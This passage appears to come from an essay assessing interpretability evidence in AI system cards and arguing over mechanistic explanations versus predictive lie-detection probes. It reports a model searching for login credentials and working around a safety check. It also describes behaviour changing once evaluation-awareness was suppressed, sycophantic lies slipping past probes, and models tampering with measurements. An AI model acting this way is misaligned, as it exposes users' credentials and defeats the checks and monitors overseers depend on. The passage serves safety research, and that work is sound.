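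Another experiment shows why a prediction should specify how much a feature will be changed and how the model's behavior should change in response. In one session, the model searched for login credentials, and either increasing or decreasing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made these searches less frequent. With the feature decreased, the model never considered searching for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. With it moderately increased, the model more often refused to continue. A researcher who measured only how often the model searched for credentials would have missed this difference.

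The researchers tested whether recognising an evaluation affects the model's behaviour by suppressing activation directions linked to that recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, rose modestly. Suppressing random directions had smaller or no significant effects. That comparison is a good control, although the experiment used an early version of the model.

The evidence is weaker where the tools disagree. The verbalizer described the model as thinking about how a grader would judge its work, but no matching autoencoder feature appeared. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but a researcher could explain away any disagreement this way unless the tools are checked on a case where the answer is known. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether these hidden thoughts affected the model's output.

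Of the steps above, the card's white-box section includes interventions, random controls and comparisons of the model before and after its later training. It doesn't describe recording predictions in advance, or testing the tools on an untrained model or one with a known mechanism.

The level of the claim matters here too. In April, Anthropic noted that when the model worked around a safety check, the active features showed that it was doing so, not that it thought this was wrong. In June, Anthropic summarised its interpretability work on Mythos 5 as indicating that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". An active feature about rule-breaking cannot establish this stronger claim alone. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presented its white-box analyses as a check on the behavioural tests, in its discussion of how reliable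 the alignment assessment was.

Outsiders have little chance of repeating this work without the weights. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with OpenAI's and Google's, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not the models themselves. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection partly applies to the April card, where Claude also sorted the flagged transcripts.

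### When prediction is enough

A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later argued against the search for faithful explanations. In a review posted under Redwood Research's article, he writes that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy and that he doubts anyone will. He would judge work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. A falsehood probe with a known error rate could catch lies even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Williams and colleagues offer some support from philosophy. They think there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and they would judge a division by how well it helps people understand the network, predict its behavior and intervene on it.

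This argument is convincing for a monitor that works under familiar conditions, though Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define what working well means and check that the benchmark resembles real use. But lie detectors matter most in unfamiliar conditions. The probes that failed on sycophantic lies had excellent scores on the kinds of truth they were trained on, and nobody could have predicted the failure from those scores. A correct account of the mechanism could have made it predictable by showing which inputs the detector depends on and when they would change.

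Researchers could test directly whether mechanistic work provides that advantage. They could choose one set of probes by accuracy alone and another by accuracy plus the interventions described above, then compare the two sets on a kind of deception absent from the data used to train and choose them.
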